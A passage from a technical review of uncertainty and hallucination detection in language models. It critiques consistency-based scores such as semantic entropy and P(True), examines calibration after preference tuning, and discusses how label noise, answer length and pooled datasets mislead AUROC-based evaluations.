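In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that most uncertainty scores for language models are a form of clustering. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning and measures how concentrated the answers are in a few groups. Other methods build a graph of similarities between answers and estimate how many groups it contains. Statisticians have long known that tight, well-separated clusters may not correspond to anything real. Chen and colleagues argue that, similarly, a tight cluster of answers shows that a model is consistent but not that it is right.

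They extend the argument to P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. Their evidence is that the hidden states behind high and low values of P(True) form separate groups. This is weak support because the model computes P(True) from those hidden states, so we should expect some separation.

Chen and colleagues also report that the methods differ in which questions they rate as uncertain. Of the 10% of questions with the highest semantic entropy, they found that only about 15% were also among the 10% with the lowest P(True), where chance would give 10%. They take this as a sign that the scores are unreliable, but it also counts against their claim that the methods all measure the same thing.

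The limitation applies to any score that uses only the model's own distribution for one prompt, whether or not the score clusters answers, as the earlier impossibility proof showed. Chen and colleagues exempt token entropy from their argument because it forms no groups, but a model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.99 has low token entropy too.

One objection the paper answers is that uncertainty scores should describe what a model believes, so low entropy on a repeated false answer is an accurate result. Chen and colleagues reply that users need to know which answers are false, and that researchers already grade these scores against correctness. The objection and the reply are both reasonable. Entropy correctly describes the model's distribution in this case, but it should not be treated as a test of truth.

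Consistency has high AUROCs on standard tests, but Chen and colleagues argue that easy cases dominate those averages, so the scores don't show that consistency is a good enough substitute for truth. The AUROCs of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones support this argument, though they also show that consistency is very useful for detecting inconsistent errors.

How well consistency predicts truth depends largely on calibration. Huang and colleagues measured an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.02 to 0.10 for the base models and 0.26 to 0.40 for the tuned ones. The critique is therefore much stronger for chatbots than for base models. Chen and colleagues consider the objection that larger models will be better calibrated, but reply that training on human preferences works against this.

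They recommend training detectors on answers that people or programs have checked. Huang and colleagues' results give this some support. On confident answers from a preference-trained version of Mistral 7B, a linear classifier on the hidden states of the middle and late layers had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.80. Final-layer entropy had an AUROC of 0.69 in the tuned Mistral model. But trained detectors do not always transfer between languages. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained classifiers on the internal signals of six models. All the classifiers did worse when the training questions were in English and the test questions in Arabic, or the reverse, even though the questions were translations.

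### How tests of detectors mislead

#### Errors in the labels

A test needs a label for every answer, and the labels often come from another language model. Villani and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano. Random labelling mistakes pull the AUROC towards 0.5:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a − b)

Here a is the share of truly false answers among those labelled false, and b is their share among those labelled correct. If a is 0.86 and b is 0.03, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.75. Labelling mistakes that aren't random can raise the score instead. If the judge tends to reject long correct answers, for example, any measure that grows with length will look better than it is.

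Some studies label an answer correct or false by its similarity to a reference answer. Chen and colleagues point out that the choice of cut-off can change which detector performs best. Alansari and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge because the similarity measure in earlier work handled Arabic badly and could miss valid paraphrases. Human checks help only with the labels they cover. In Huang and colleagues' study, two people confirmed that 493 of 500 answers labelled as confident errors were false, but they did not check the answers labelled correct.

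#### Answer length

The length of an answer can make a model look more or less certain than it is. In Huang and colleagues' study, a base Mistral model answered in about 3 tokens and made 186 confident errors at a probability threshold of 0.95. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered in 10 to 12 tokens and made 13. The entropy of its first token had fallen from 3.15 to 1.98, so the model had not become more cautious. Its longer answers had a lower average probability because they contained more words that could have been different. At a threshold of 0.80, the fine-tuned model made more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

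Longer answers also tend to have a higher maximum entropy, which is half of the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES). If 5% of tokens have an entropy above some value, and tokens are independent, a five-token answer contains at least one such token 23% of the time and a forty-token answer 87% of the time. Since false answers are often longer, every test should include length as a baseline. Villani and colleagues did this, and CES beat length in 85% of the experiments.

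#### Easy and mixed datasets

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The error rate differed by a factor of 37 between subject areas. Pooling such data can inflate the AUROC. Suppose 2% of 500 answers to easy questions are false, as are 74% of 500 answers to hard ones. A score that depends only on which set a question belongs to would have an AUROC of 0.88 on the pooled answers, although it can't distinguish true answers from false ones within either set. Researchers should therefore report results for each dataset separately.

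In the same study, semantic entropy and two other detectors tended to rate correct answers as more suspicious than false ones. The study used only 150 answers per model and five samples per question, so this result may not apply elsewhere, but it shows that even the direction of a score needs checking on a new model.

Some papers report the area under the precision–recall curve instead of the AUROC. Random guessing then gets a score equal to the share of answers that are false, so if 78% of the answers are false, a score of 0.78 is no better than guessing. Alansari and colleagues use the AUROC as their main measure for this reason.

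The models in these tests are also no longer current. The newest models Villani and colleagues tested belong to the GPT-4.1 family, and the largest Huang and colleagues tested has 14 billion parameters. Since post-training changes entropy so much, the AUROCs from these tests may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

#### A worked example with 1,000 answers

An AUROC does not show how many false answers reach the user. Take 1,000 confident answers from the tuned Mistral 7B. At the rates that Huang and colleagues measured, 746 are correct and 254 are false. If a system withholds the fifth with the highest final-layer entropy, the accuracy of the rest rises from 74.6% to 77.7%:

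| | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 746 | 254 |
| Withheld | 124 | 76 |
| Shown to the user | 622 | 178 |

The system withholds 30% of the false answers (76) and 17% of the correct ones (124). Withholding 200 answers at random would have removed 51 false ones, so using the score removes 25 more. More than a fifth of the answers the user sees are still false. If a correct answer is again worth 1 point and a wrong one −c, the system loses 124 points by withholding correct answers and avoids losing 76c by withholding false ones, so withholding is worthwhile only if c is above 1.63.

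Two scores with the same AUROC can also leave different shares of false answers after the system withholds those with the highest values. Suppose score A gives half of the false answers (127) a high value and all other answers the same lower value. Score B gives half of the correct answers (373) a low value and all other answers the same higher value. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. If the system withholds the 127 answers with the highest values, choosing at random among ties, 15% of the remaining answers are false with score A and 23% with score B.

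Chen and colleagues propose fixing the share of correct answers that a detector wrongly flags, and reporting the share of false answers it catches at that setting. They suggest a limit below 0.1%. With 746 correct answers, that would allow no false alarms, so a reliable measurement would take many thousands of correct answers. A limit of 5% would allow 37, which is enough for a rough estimate.
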